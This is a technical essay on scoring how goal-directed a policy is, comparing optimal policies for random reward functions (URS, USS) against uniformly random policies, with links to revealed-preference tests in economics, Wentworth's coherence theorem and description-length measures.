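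Xu and Rivera ran into this problem in worlds with random transition probabilities. They solved 10,000 random reward functions, and the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. They concluded that the distribution was roughly uniform. But in a world with a million policies, a policy with a score of 100 would come up about once in 10,000 samples, so counts this low can't distinguish it from an ordinary policy.

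Their way round the problem is to estimate the reverse probability. Toss a fair coin, and produce a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. Given the policy but not the coin, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Write u for P(π | URS) and v for P(π | UPS). By Bayes' theorem, the answer is

p = ½u / (½u + ½v) = u / (u + v)

The probability of tails is 1 − p = v / (u + v). Dividing one by the other gives

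p / (1 − p) = u / v = G

A score of 1 corresponds to p = 0.5, a score of 9 to p = 0.9, and a score of 99 to p = 0.99. These values hold only if the two methods contribute equal numbers of policies. With twice as many policies from UPS as from URS, for example, p/(1 − p) is half of G.

The counting problem is now a classification problem, which machine learning has good tools for. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a new example is to belong to each category. Here the examples are policies, and the labels record which method produced them. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, a classifier trained with the usual penalty for confident errors would learn p exactly. It doesn't need repeated examples of the same policy, because it can learn what policies from URS have in common. This makes the method practical, but the estimate for a particular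 policy then relies on similar-looking policies having similar scores.

The value of p depends on the assumption that both methods were equally likely beforehand, but G doesn't. G is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which observing the policy changes the odds in favour of URS. If only one policy in a thousand came from URS, a G of 4,096 would raise the odds from 1:999 to about 4:1, or a probability of about 80%.

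Orseau and colleagues used a similar calculation in 2018 to estimate the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". As Xu and Rivera describe it, the method averages over possible goals to find how likely a nearly optimal agent would be to take the observed actions. It then does the same for possible devices and divides the first average by the sum of the two. The method uses a sequence of observed actions, whereas computing G requires the whole policy, including what it does in unobserved states. It also allows devices to have unequal prior weights, while UPS weights all policies equally. Xu and Rivera describe UPS as a rough approximation to this average over devices and call the earlier definition more elegant.

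### Features are not the whole policy

The identity p/(1 − p) = G holds only if the classifier receives the whole policy. If it receives a summary instead, even a perfect classifier can only estimate the ratio of the summary's probability under URS to its probability under UPS. This ratio is the average score of the policies that share the summary.

The estimate can be far from the true score. In the building with five rooms and eight doors, suppose the classifier's only input is whether rooms 1 and 2 lead to the same outcome. Under URS they always do, and under UPS they do one time in eight, so the estimated ratio is 8 for every policy in which they agree. One of these is the consistent policy, which has a true score of 4,096. Another goes to the garden from rooms 1 and 2 and to three other places from the remaining rooms, and its true score is 0. If the classifier's only input is the outcome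 chosen in room 1, every policy gets an estimate of 1.

Xu and Rivera gave some of their classifiers the full policy and a table of the world's transitions. They gave others summaries, such as how long the policy takes to enter a repeating loop, how long the loop is, or whether the policy stays put in a given state. In the two-state world, the number of states in which the policy stays put is enough to determine its score, because the only policies that share a number are the two that settle in one state, and their scores are equal.

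This fails with a third state, C. Suppose the agent can move between any two states. One policy goes to C from A and B and stays there. Another also stays in C, but alternates between A and B if it starts in either. Both stay put in exactly one state, so a classifier that received only the number of such states would give them the same estimate. But as γ approaches 1, the second policy's score falls to 0, like that of "stay, stay", because its two loops would have to tie for it to be optimal. The first policy is optimal whenever staying in C is the best loop and going there directly is the best route, so its score stays above 0.

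### Baselines between random and optimal

Very high scores are hard to estimate even with the whole policy as input. For the consistent policy in five rooms, p is 4,096/4,097, or 0.99976. A classifier that returned 0.999 would imply a score of 999, and one that returned 0.9999 would imply 9,999. An error of less than a thousandth in p therefore changes the score by a factor of ten. Xu and Rivera expect this problem when policies from the two methods are too easy to tell apart, and they suggest comparing them in stages. Their example uses uniform sparsity sampling, or USS, which gives random rewards to only some of the states or transitions:

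P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

A separate classifier estimates each ratio on the right. If URS lies between the other two methods, both ratios are closer to 1 than their product, so the classifiers can output less extreme probabilities.

The same approach works in the rooms, with an ε-greedy sampler as the intermediate stage. If ε is 0.64, this sampler produces the consistent policy about 68 times as often as UPS does, and exact URS produces it about 61 times as often as the ε-greedy sampler. The product of the unrounded ratios is 4,096. Each classifier now has to learn a probability of about 0.985, where a small error changes the estimated ratio much less. The errors in the two ratios still multiply, so if both ratios are 20% too high, the final score is 44% too high.

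Xu and Rivera also propose uniform value sampling as a stage in between. It assigns each state a random value between −1 and 1, representing the best return available from that state, then draws a reward function consistent with those values and picks an optimal policy. The last step is easy because the values are already known, so the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Normally an algorithm has to compute the values first, which is the slow part.

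They don't specify how to draw the reward function in the second step, and the choice affects which policies are likely. For the rewards to be consistent with the values, at least one action in each state must achieve exactly the assigned value, and no action may exceed it. If we pick that action at random in each state and then fit the rewards around it, every policy is equally likely, so this version is the same as UPS and can't serve as an intermediate stage. Drawing rewards uniformly from all the consistent ones between −1 and 1 instead favours actions that lead to high-value states, and this version does fall between random and goal-seeking behaviour.

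Their last suggestion, uniform trajectory sampling, starts with a random path through the world, draws a reward function that makes the path optimal, and then finds an optimal policy for that reward function. In the rooms, this produces the same policies as URS, because if going from room 1 to the garden is optimal, then the garden is the best outcome and the policy goes there from every room.

### The same problem in economics

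Economists face a similar problem when they test whether consumers are rational. A revealed-preference test takes a record of what someone bought at different prices and checks whether some utility function would make every purchase the best one the person could afford. The record fails if it contains a contradiction, such as the person buying bundle X when they could have afforded bundle Y, and later buying Y when X would have cost less. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) observes that it is hard to know whether a pass is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes".

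*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposed measuring a test's power by simulation. A computer makes random purchases at the same prices and with the same budgets as the real consumer, and the test's power is the share of these random records that fail it. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) gives an example with zero power, in which the larger of two budgets can buy everything the smaller one can and more. Someone who spends the whole budget each time can't contradict themselves, so no random record fails. This is like the building with one room. In the building with eight doors, the corresponding test is whether a policy is consistent, and its power is 0 with one room, 87.5% with two and 99.98% with five.

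Andreoni and colleagues also calculated the power of two real experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner, and in the other they chose between gambles. Random choosers failed the test 75% of the time in the first experiment and 91% in the second, while the real participants failed 9% and 44%.

*Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (Selten, 1989) analyses an index that combines these two kinds of figure, r − a, where r is the share of real observations that agree with a theory and a is the share of all possible observations that would agree with it. Selten compared this index with other measures, including the ratio r/a, and showed that a set of plausible requirements leads to r − a. G has the form of the ratio, and the two indices disagree for these experiments.

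| | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants who pass (r) | 91% | 56% |
| Random choosers who pass (a) | 25% | 9% |
| Difference, r − a | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Ratio, r/a | 3.6 | 6.2 |

Rationality does better in the first experiment according to the difference, and better in the second according to the ratio.

*Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) gives a more extreme example. It compares four theories of spending using data on 671 Spanish households. The theory that households plan their spending over a lifetime has the highest ratio, 6.7, but the published figures imply that only one household passed the test. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from −6.5 to 19.8, and the difference for this theory is close to zero. A ratio of two tiny numbers can be large and almost meaningless, and estimates of G carry the same risk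 when both probabilities are around one in a million. Using the difference instead wouldn't help, because for a single policy among a million it would nearly always be close to zero.

Tolerating mistakes can also weaken tests of rationality in economics. Real consumers often fail the exact test, so economists commonly let them waste a small share of their budget. Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, simulated random purchases for three sets of data and found that almost 90% of them passed with an allowance of 5%, and more than 97% with an allowance of 10%. Earlier researchers had used such allowances to conclude that people were very close to rational. The effect depends on the budgets, though. In the two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues analysed, 59% and 80% of random choosers still failed with an allowance of 5%. G has an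 advantage over a simple pass rate because its top scores fall automatically when the URS sampler makes more mistakes and spreads its probability over more policies. Here they fell from 4,096 to 1,565.

Economists still disagree about what to use as the baseline. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that rational choice has many alternatives, none of which is an obvious benchmark. Andreoni and colleagues object that uniformly random choices ignore how people actually behave, and they build artificial consumers by mixing the choices of real ones. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, avoid specifying a random chooser. They assume that purchases change smoothly with prices and incomes, and calculate how many observations are needed to detect a departure of a given size from rationality. They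 present the method mainly as theory because applying it requires knowing how quickly purchases can change.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, criticise Bronars's method because its results depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution. They instead take the proportions in which a consumer bought the goods on each occasion and randomly reassign them among the occasions. The consumer counts as rational only if the real record is more consistent than the shuffled ones, which would suggest that its consistency depends on how the choices match the circumstances.

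The same idea exposes a weakness of UPS. Suppose the doors are in the same order in all five rooms, and a policy always takes the leftmost one. It reaches the same outcome every time and scores 4,096, although a simple habit would explain its behavior just as well as a goal. Shuffling its choices of door between rooms changes nothing, so a shuffled baseline would give no evidence of a goal. Now suppose the order of the doors differs between rooms, and a policy takes the third door in one room, the first in the next and so on, always ending up in the garden. It also scores 4,096, but shuffling its choices would usually send it to several different places. UPS gives both policies the same score because it compares them only with an agent that chooses each door at random, not with one that follows a simple habit.

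## Sparse reward functions as a stand-in for simple goals

URS is equally likely to sample any reward function, including ones nobody would call a goal. In a world with ten states and four actions in each, it draws 40 unrelated rewards, one for each action in each state, and a policy gets credit for being optimal for them however arbitrary they are. Xu and Rivera don't want "convoluted, degenerate reward functions" to explain a policy's behaviour, so they favour sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions. They do so because a few rewards are simpler to specify than a reward for every state or transition.

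The use of sparse reward functions as a stand-in for simple goals goes back to Ng and Russell. According to The Gradient, to choose among the many reward functions that fit a policy, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards. This pushes most rewards to zero, and in one of their examples only a single state has a reward.

Xu and Rivera also favour sparse rewards because they expect these rewards to require planning and so produce far-sighted policies. If every transition has its own reward, an agent can often do fairly well by always choosing the transition with the largest reward. When most transitions give no reward, the available actions usually have the same immediate reward, so the agent has to choose between them by what comes later.

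### How USS works

Uniform sparsity sampling produces a policy in four steps:

1. Count the transitions in the world, N, and draw a whole number k from 1 to N, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick k different transitions at random.
3. Give each of them a random reward between −1 and 1, and give all the others zero.
4. Find an optimal policy for these rewards, choosing at random if several tie.

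The same steps work with states in place of transitions, and step 4 can allow for mistakes in the same way as URS.

For larger systems, Xu and Rivera fix k at 1% of N. This wouldn't work in the ten-state world, where 1% of 40 transitions is less than one. For the taxi experiment, Xu instead gave random rewards only to terminal states, where a run ends. The building with rooms and doors already works this way, because its rewards are assigned to outcomes.

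Xu and Rivera also suggest drawing rewards from a high-variance distribution and perhaps discarding those below a threshold. The distribution has to make a few rewards much larger than the rest. High variance alone doesn't ensure this, since multiplying every reward by 100 raises the variance without changing which policies are optimal. For example, we could draw each reward uniformly from −1 to 1 and raise it to the ninth power. About 7% of rewards would be more than half the maximum size, compared with 50% without the ninth power, and ties would still have probability zero.

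Replacing URS with USS in the score gives P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS). The ratio P(π | USS) / P(π | URS) is meant to isolate sparsity. Xu and Rivera interpret it as a measure of how sparse a policy's reward functions are, given that the policy is already somewhat coherent.

### Drawing k uniformly gives mostly dense rewards

With 40 transitions, k averages 20.5, so a reward function drawn from USS has rewards on about half of the transitions on average. Only one in ten has rewards on four or fewer.

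This leaves few states where an agent would have to look past the next step. On average, 6.4 of the ten states have no rewarded action when k is 4, and 0.5 when k is 20. The average over all values of k is 1.8, so in more than eight states out of ten at least one action has an immediate reward or penalty.

One USS draw in 40 has k = 40, which makes it the same as a URS draw. USS therefore produces every policy at least one fortieth as often as URS does (a USS-to-URS ratio of at least 0.025), even if no sparse reward function makes that policy optimal.

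Xu, Ngo and Soto considered favouring lower values of k but were unsure of the most principled way to do so. One option is to make the probability of each k proportional to 1/k. The average k would then fall to 9.3, and 49% of draws would have four rewards or fewer.

### One reward in the two-state world

The effect of real sparsity is easiest to see with k = 1. Suppose one of the four transitions in the two-state world has a reward, positive or negative with equal chance, and the other three have none. This gives eight equally likely cases.

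| Transition | Optimal policies if the reward is positive | Optimal policies if it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| staying in A | stay, switch | switch, stay; switch, switch |
| staying in B | switch, stay | stay, switch; switch, switch |
| A to B | switch, switch | stay, stay; stay, switch |
| B to A | switch, switch | stay, stay; switch, stay |

A positive reward for going from A to B makes "switch, switch" the only optimal policy, because the agent has to return to A before it can collect the reward again. A negative reward for the same move only requires the agent to stay in A. From B, it can either stay there or go to A and remain there, since neither incurs the penalty.

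A tie counts half towards each policy's draw probability. The last column compares this probability with the one under URS at γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Optimality probability | Draw probability | USS/UPS | USS/URS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| stay, switch | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.74 |
| switch, stay | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.74 |
| switch, switch | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 1.29 |

The USS probabilities are the same for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. With a single positive reward, the best policy reaches it as quickly and repeats it as often as possible, whatever the discount factor. So one reward is enough to favour policies that look ahead, but it takes at least two to favour policies that give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

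The ordering has also changed. Under URS at γ = 0.9, the two policies that settle in one state scored highest, but now "switch, switch" does. The ratio of USS to URS is supposed to pick out simple goals, yet it is highest for "stay, stay", the policy that never goes anywhere. For this policy, the ratio grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because URS then almost never produces it.

### Penalties, and the choice between zero and nearly zero

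Negative rewards cause this result. With a single penalty and no other rewards, any policy that avoids the penalised action is optimal. In the ten-state world, three quarters of all policies (786,432) avoid it, and USS picks one of these at random. Every transition is equally likely to have the penalty, so across such draws every policy is equally likely to be picked, as under UPS.

So with k = 1, half the draws from USS are random policies. These draws add 0.5 to every policy's USS/UPS score, including that of "stay, stay", which gets nothing from the other half. If the single reward were always positive, the scores in the two-state world would be 0 for "stay, stay", 1 for each policy that settles in one state and 2 for "switch, switch". The first published version of the proposal predicted that many policies would score 0 with k = 1, which is correct for positive rewards but not for the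 stated range of −1 to 1.

Penalties matter much less when k is uniform, because only about one draw in 40 has no positive reward at all.

Xu and Rivera describe USS in two ways, with the remaining rewards either exactly zero or only close to it, and the difference can be large. In the building with five rooms and eight doors, if just one of the eight outcomes gets a reward or a penalty and the rest get exactly zero, a policy that always goes to the garden scores about 2,049, which is about half its URS score of 4,096. A policy that goes to a different outcome from each room scores about 0.37, because it is sometimes among the 16,807 policies that avoid a penalised outcome. URS never produces that policy, so the policy's ratio of USS to URS is infinite, while the garden policy's ratio is about 0.5.

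If the other outcomes have tiny random rewards instead, one of them is always slightly better than the rest. An agent avoiding the penalised outcome then goes to the same place from every room, so scattered policies never occur and USS gives the same results as URS. With exact zeros, the agent acts at random when its available outcomes have equal rewards. In the two-state world, choosing between exact zeros and tiny rewards does not affect the draw probabilities, because tiny rewards on either side of zero are equally likely to break each tie either way.

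### Rewards only at the end

John Wentworth, commenting on the first post, suggested excluding contrived reward functions more strictly by allowing no rewards along the way. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) develops the idea. Suppose an agent cares only about which state it is in at some distant time. Before then, a state's value equals the highest value among the states the agent can move to next, and an optimal policy always moves to a state with that value. Wentworth then starts from a given policy and asks whether any such assignment of values fits it.

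None does for "switch, switch". The policy leaves each state when it could have stayed, so B must be worth more than A and A must be worth more than B. "Stay, stay" also fails, since staying in A implies that A is worth more and staying in B implies the opposite. Only the two policies that settle in one state pass. One-reward USS gives its highest score to "switch, switch" because it can reward each crossing, which Wentworth excludes.

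This argument assumes that a policy never consistently chooses one of two equally good options. Wentworth describes two ways to handle ties. Under the first, an agent must choose at random between equally good options, so a deterministic choice shows a strict preference. Under the second, an agent may choose either option, but the values can't all be equal. His example is someone who swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Under the first rule, no assignment of values fits these choices. Under the second, the three foods must have the same value, but other things may differ in value, so the person could still have a goal unrelated to these foods.

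Wentworth later proved, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, that contradictions of this kind link all the final states exactly when the policy is optimal only if all final values are equal. An example is a policy that always stays put in a world where every state is reachable from every other. The proof requires that there be no rewards before the end, because otherwise we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step. Wentworth compares this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges produces it, but in a region without charges the field must obey certain equations, no matter how the charges outside are arranged. The theorem also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent knows its current state. Wentworth says the proof breaks completely if the agent is uncertain about its current state.

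Ngo's reply turned the test into something closer to a score. He imagined drawing a boundary around a part of the world with no rewards, so that a policy can get reward only by leaving, and treating the exits as terminal states. He then proposed three checks. The first is whether the policy takes the shortest path to the exit it chooses. The second is whether, for any two exits, there is a number of steps such that the policy always goes to the first unless the second is at least that many steps closer. The third is whether these comparisons put all the exits in a single order. A score could allow for a few violations. Using different exits from different places isn't by itself a violation, since several exits may be almost equally good.

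The number of steps in the second check shows how much more one exit is worth than another. Suppose exit X has a reward of 1, exit Y has 0.7 and γ is 0.9. Three extra steps reduce the value of X to 0.729, still above 0.7, but four reduce it to 0.656. The agent should therefore go to X unless Y is at least four steps closer. If the number for Y and a third exit Z is three, the number for X and Z must be six or seven. Ngo's last check requires only a consistent order, so a policy with a number of 20 for X and Z would pass even though no rewards would make it optimal.

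Xu pointed out that the test depends on the shape of the environment. In a tree, where an agent can never return to a state and only one path connects any two states, every policy passes. We can give high values to the states along the policy's path and low values to the ones it skips, and these values can't conflict because the policy never reaches the same choice by another path. One standard way of describing a language model as an agent produces a tree, because each state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of a word. Every language model therefore passes, which Xu found unsatisfying.

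Xu's own measure does no better there. In a tree whose branches all have the same shape, we can turn any policy into any other by relabelling the actions, and this doesn't change how likely any set of rewards is. All policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, so every one scores exactly 1 under URS or USS. Xu's measure and Wentworth's test both need environments where different routes lead to the same place. Xu used Wentworth's test to make deliberately incoherent policies for the taxi experiment.

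### Sparse is not the same as simple

There are good reasons to associate sparsity with simplicity. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that sparse reward functions are easy to debug and verify, and that many rewards in real tasks are naturally sparse. Xu and Rivera present USS as a simplified version of a simplicity prior, which is a probability distribution that favours simple reward functions in general.

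But some simple goals are dense. "A reward of 1 everywhere except in one state" is a short description, yet in a world with ten states it gives nine of them a non-zero reward. USS can draw nine non-zero rewards, but it draws them independently, so they will never all be equal.

In a world that goes on forever, this reward function has a sparse equivalent. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount and leaves a single penalty of −1. The number of non-zero rewards therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, avoid this by counting only transitions with rewards above a base level, which is usually zero. *DISCOVER* (2025) likewise treats a reward of −1 in every state outside the goal as sparse, although USS would count it as dense. The dense form can make a task easier to learn. Koenig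 and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising an agent for each action can be enough to make a goal-reaching task tractable for standard learning algorithms.

The zero point does matter if reaching the goal ends the run. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step and 0 on arrival. If we added 2 to every reward, then at γ = 0.9 wandering forever would have a discounted return of 10 and arriving would have a return of only 2, so the agent would avoid the goal.

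Besides changing its zero point, we can rewrite a reward function using potential-based shaping, a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) cite in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. We choose any number Φ for each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every transition. Along any path these additions cancel out, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policies don't change.

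Suppose the only reward in the two-state world is 1 for staying in B. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 1, the rewards become:

| Transition | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| staying in A | 0 | −0.05 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.4 |
| staying in B | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.55 |

The new reward function looks dense and arbitrary, but "switch, stay" is still the only optimal policy. Shaping can also remove rewards, because it has one free number for each state, which is enough to set the reward for one action in every state to zero. Any reward function in the two-state world therefore has an equivalent with at most two non-zero rewards, and any in the ten-state world has one with at most 30. A quarter of the draws from USS have k above 30, so shaping could remove some of their non-zero rewards.

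A better measure of sparsity would count the non-zero rewards in the sparsest equivalent version of the reward function. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes a related method called EPIC, which removes shaping from two reward functions before measuring how different they are. Even with the better measure, sparsity would not be the same as simplicity. On a large chessboard, "a reward of 1 on every white square" is a simple rule, but changing the zero point still leaves half the squares with a non-zero reward. Three rewards of arbitrary sizes in arbitrary places are sparse, but no short rule describes them, and specifying each place takes more bits in a larger world.

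Sparsity is also only loosely related to planning. Molinghen and Lenaerts built an environment with 101 transitions, three of which led to a rewarded goal. Removing four unrewarded transitions raised the reward density from 2.97% to 3.09%, but an agent exploring at random reached the goal less often. In another experiment, they gave extra rewards for completing parts of a task, either immediately or up to four steps later. The density was the same for every delay, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter. How far ahead an agent has to look depends on the delay between its decisions and their rewards, which k doesn't control.

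This affects USS most when the policies come from training instead of an exact calculation. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents to find an invisible path and remember it. Agents using a type of memory network called RetNet succeeded in 16% of test runs when rewarded only for finishing, and in 75% when rewarded for each step of progress along the path. A third reward function gave a tiny reward for re-entering familiar squares. It was as dense as the second and had the same optimal policy as the first, but agents trained on it succeeded in only 7% of runs. Differences between policies trained on sparse and dense rewards may therefore reflect how easy the rewards were to learn from, as well as which goals they express.

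## From probability to description length

Counting non-zero rewards is a crude way to judge how simple a goal is. Information theory measures simplicity by description length in bits, and any probability can be converted into such a length. After this conversion, the score G compares the lengths of two descriptions of the same policy, one that lists its actions and one that specifies a goal for it.

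### Short codes for likely policies

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every possible message. Giving short strings to common messages keeps the average length down. For example, if four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, we can use the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all the strings had the same length. Each string's length here equals −log₂ p, where p is the message's probability. No code has a shorter average if its messages must stay distinguishable when they run together. If −log₂ p isn't a whole number, the code has to round up, which adds about a bit.

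Under UPS every policy is equally likely, so every policy has the same description length. In a world with ten states and four actions, each action takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the whole policy takes 20. In general, for |S| states and |A| actions, the description length is |S| log₂ |A| bits, which is the number of bits needed to send the policy as a table.

Now suppose that the sender and the receiver use a code designed for URS. Both know the world, the discount factor and the distribution of rewards. The ideal code spends −log₂ P(π | URS) bits on a policy π, where P(π | URS) is its draw probability. Compared with the table, it saves

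|S| log₂ |A| + log₂ P(π | URS) = log₂ G(π)

bits, because P(π | UPS) is 1 divided by the number of policies.

In the building with five rooms and eight doors in each, the table takes 3 bits per room, or 15 bits in total. Describing the policy that always goes to the garden by its goal takes 3 bits, enough to pick one of eight outcomes. The receiver knows the building and can work out which door leads to the garden from each room. The goal description is 12 bits shorter than the table, which corresponds to the score of 2¹² = 4,096.

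Savings can also be negative. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9 and random transition rewards, the costs in bits are:

| Policy | As a table | Through its rewards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 2 | 5.1 | −3.1 |
| stay, switch | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| switch, stay | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| switch, switch | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A policy that URS never produces, such as a scattered policy that goes to a different outcome from each of the five rooms, has no string in the URS code. A combined code solves this by starting each string with one extra bit that indicates whether a goal or a table follows. The garden policy then takes 4 bits and the scattered policy takes 16.

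Large savings rarely happen by chance. The average score over all policies is 1, so a random policy has at most a 1 in 2ˢ chance of saving s bits or more. For 12 bits the limit is 1 in 4,096, which the building reaches exactly because 8 of its 32,768 policies are consistent. The limit holds for any distribution over reward functions, provided the researcher chose it before seeing the policy. Someone who tries 16 distributions and reports the best result should subtract four bits from the saving, because a lucky result is then up to 16 times as likely.

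### The average saving depends on the world

We can also average the saving over the policies that URS produces, weighting each by its draw probability:

Σ P(π | URS) log₂ [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

This quantity is the relative entropy between URS and UPS, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because UPS is uniform, the relative entropy also equals the length of the table minus the average length of the URS code. This is 15 − 3 = 12 bits in the building, but only 0.28 bits in the two-state world at γ = 0.9, where the table is 2 bits long. Random policies take more bits to describe with the URS code than with the table, by an average of 0.50 bits in the two-state world.

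The average saving depends only on the world and the reward distribution. If it is close to zero, the score can provide little information about the policies that URS typically produces, however purposeful they are. For example, if every door in the building has its own independent reward, all policies are equally likely under URS and the average saving is zero. A world with a low average can still contain a few policies with high scores, but URS will rarely produce them. In a world with about a million policies, URS produces a policy with a score of 1,000 only once in a thousand draws, so that policy adds only about 0.01 bits to the average.

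Xu and Rivera may have met this limit in their worlds with random transition probabilities, where optimal policies seemed to be spread almost evenly. A modest saving is still possible there. For example, URS might spread its draws evenly over one eighth of the policies in a world with ten states and four actions. Each of those policies would then save 3 bits out of 20, but the most common one would usually appear only three times in 10,000 draws.

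### How a short code can describe a real-valued goal

A goal can be described in 3 bits, even though a reward drawn from a continuous range has endlessly many digits, because the sender doesn't need to transmit the reward function exactly. Any reward function in the policy's cone (the set of reward functions that make it optimal) will lead the receiver to the same policy.

If a world has a single unknown reward between −1 and 1, and a policy is optimal whenever this reward exceeds 0.5, two binary digits are enough to describe a suitable reward. The first selects the upper half of the range, and the second selects the upper half of that. If the policy were optimal only in a range of width 0.002, a thousandth of the total, the description would need about ten digits, because a smaller range has to be specified more precisely.

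With many rewards, sending digits one reward at a time can be wasteful, because a cone may be long and thin while the regions fixed by a few digits are boxes. In another method, the message length depends only on the cone's volume. The sender and the receiver share a numbered list of random reward functions, made before either has seen the policy. The sender finds the first one that makes the policy optimal and transmits its number. The receiver looks up that reward function and computes its optimal policy. For the garden policy, one reward function in eight makes it optimal, so the number is 8 on average and takes about 3 bits to write. For a policy with a draw probability of one in a million, the number takes about 20 bits. Marking where the number ends takes a few more bits.

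None of these lengths includes the computation the receiver needs to turn a goal into a policy. This computation is trivial when the receiver only has to find the best door, but in a larger world it may be enormous even if the goal has a short description.

### Adding up goals or choosing the best one

Xu, Ngo and Soto pointed out in their first post that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, and that many policies can be optimal for the same reward function. Both facts affect the length of a policy's description. Suppose each reward function u in a finite list has probability w(u). Describing a policy as optimal for u takes −log₂ w(u) bits to name u, plus log₂ m bits to pick out the policy from the m policies optimal for u.

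Measuring description length in bits deals with two troublesome reward functions. In the ten-state world, the all-zero function leaves all 2²⁰ policies tied, so after naming it the sender still needs 20 bits to specify the policy. A function tailored to one policy leaves no ties, but describing it ordinarily takes 20 bits too, because it has to identify the action to favour in each state.

The draw probability combines all the functions instead of using just one:

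P(π) = Σ w(u) P(π | u)

where P(π | u) is 1/m if π is one of the m optimal policies for u, and 0 otherwise. A sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest term. A larger probability means a shorter code, so

−log₂ P(π) ≤ the smallest value of [−log₂ w(u) − log₂ P(π | u)]

Summing over reward functions therefore never gives a longer code than naming the single best one. With URS, the sum gives a finite length, but naming any particular reward function would require an infinitely long code because each one has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

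The two methods can rank policies differently. Suppose a distribution for the building gives probability 1/16 to a function that rewards only the kitchen, and no other function puts the kitchen first. It also gives probability 1/256 to each of 64 more elaborate functions, which all put the garden first but rank the other outcomes differently. The remaining functions favour other outcomes.

| Policy | Cost using the sum | Cost using the best goal |
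|---|---|---|
| always the kitchen | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| always the garden | 2 bits | 8 bits |

Using the sum gives the garden policy a shorter description than the kitchen policy, and using the best goal reverses the order. The garden policy's description is six bits longer under the best goal, because it takes log₂ 64 bits to specify which of the 64 functions applies. Those bits aren't needed to describe behaviour, since all 64 functions lead to the same doors, but they would matter to someone who wanted to know what the agent was after. The sum therefore better measures how likely goal-seeking is to produce a policy, while the best goal better measures whether the policy's purpose can be described briefly.

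### A sum over goals, compared with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also use a sum. For a record of actions y, they calculate

M_g(y) = Σ w(u) π_u(y)

where π_u(y) is the probability that an agent with goal u, which sometimes makes mistakes, would take those actions. The weights w(u) can be equal, or they can be 2 to the power of minus the length of the goal's description. A second sum, M_d(y), covers devices, which respond to their inputs by fixed rules and have no goal. The logarithm of M_g/M_d is again a difference between two code lengths. For devices they also state the guarantee that comes from summing: the mixture costs at most log 1/w more than any one device of weight w.

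They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device chose its move from what was in front of it and the direction of its last move. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Converted into bits, some of the costs were:

| Movement | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| to a balloon, taking 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
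| in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| 100 random steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

For the triangle that went straight to its balloon, naming one of four equally weighted balloons accounts for at most 2 of the 16.3 bits. The rest comes from ties between equally good moves and from not knowing the error rate in advance.

The number of bits the agent description saves depends on the baseline. A uniformly random code uses 2 bits per step, or 132 bits for the 66-step journey. The agent description is 28 bits shorter than that code but only 17 bits shorter than the device description, because a device can also account for some of the pattern. Comparing with devices would also remove the apparent purpose of the policy that always takes the leftmost door. When the doors are in the same order in every room, "always take door 1" and "always go to the garden" each take 3 bits, so describing the policy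 by its goal is no shorter than describing it as a habit.

For the random steps, both descriptions are longer than the 200 bits of the uniform code, so neither compresses the behaviour. Because Orseau and colleagues allow only agents and devices, their method still returns a 92% probability that the system is a device.

The result also depends on which goals are allowed. One triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal took 132.9 bits, more than the 93.0 bits needed to describe it as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description took only 43.7 bits. URS doesn't include such changes, since each policy it produces is optimal for one unchanging reward function.

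### The best goal, with a penalty for complexity

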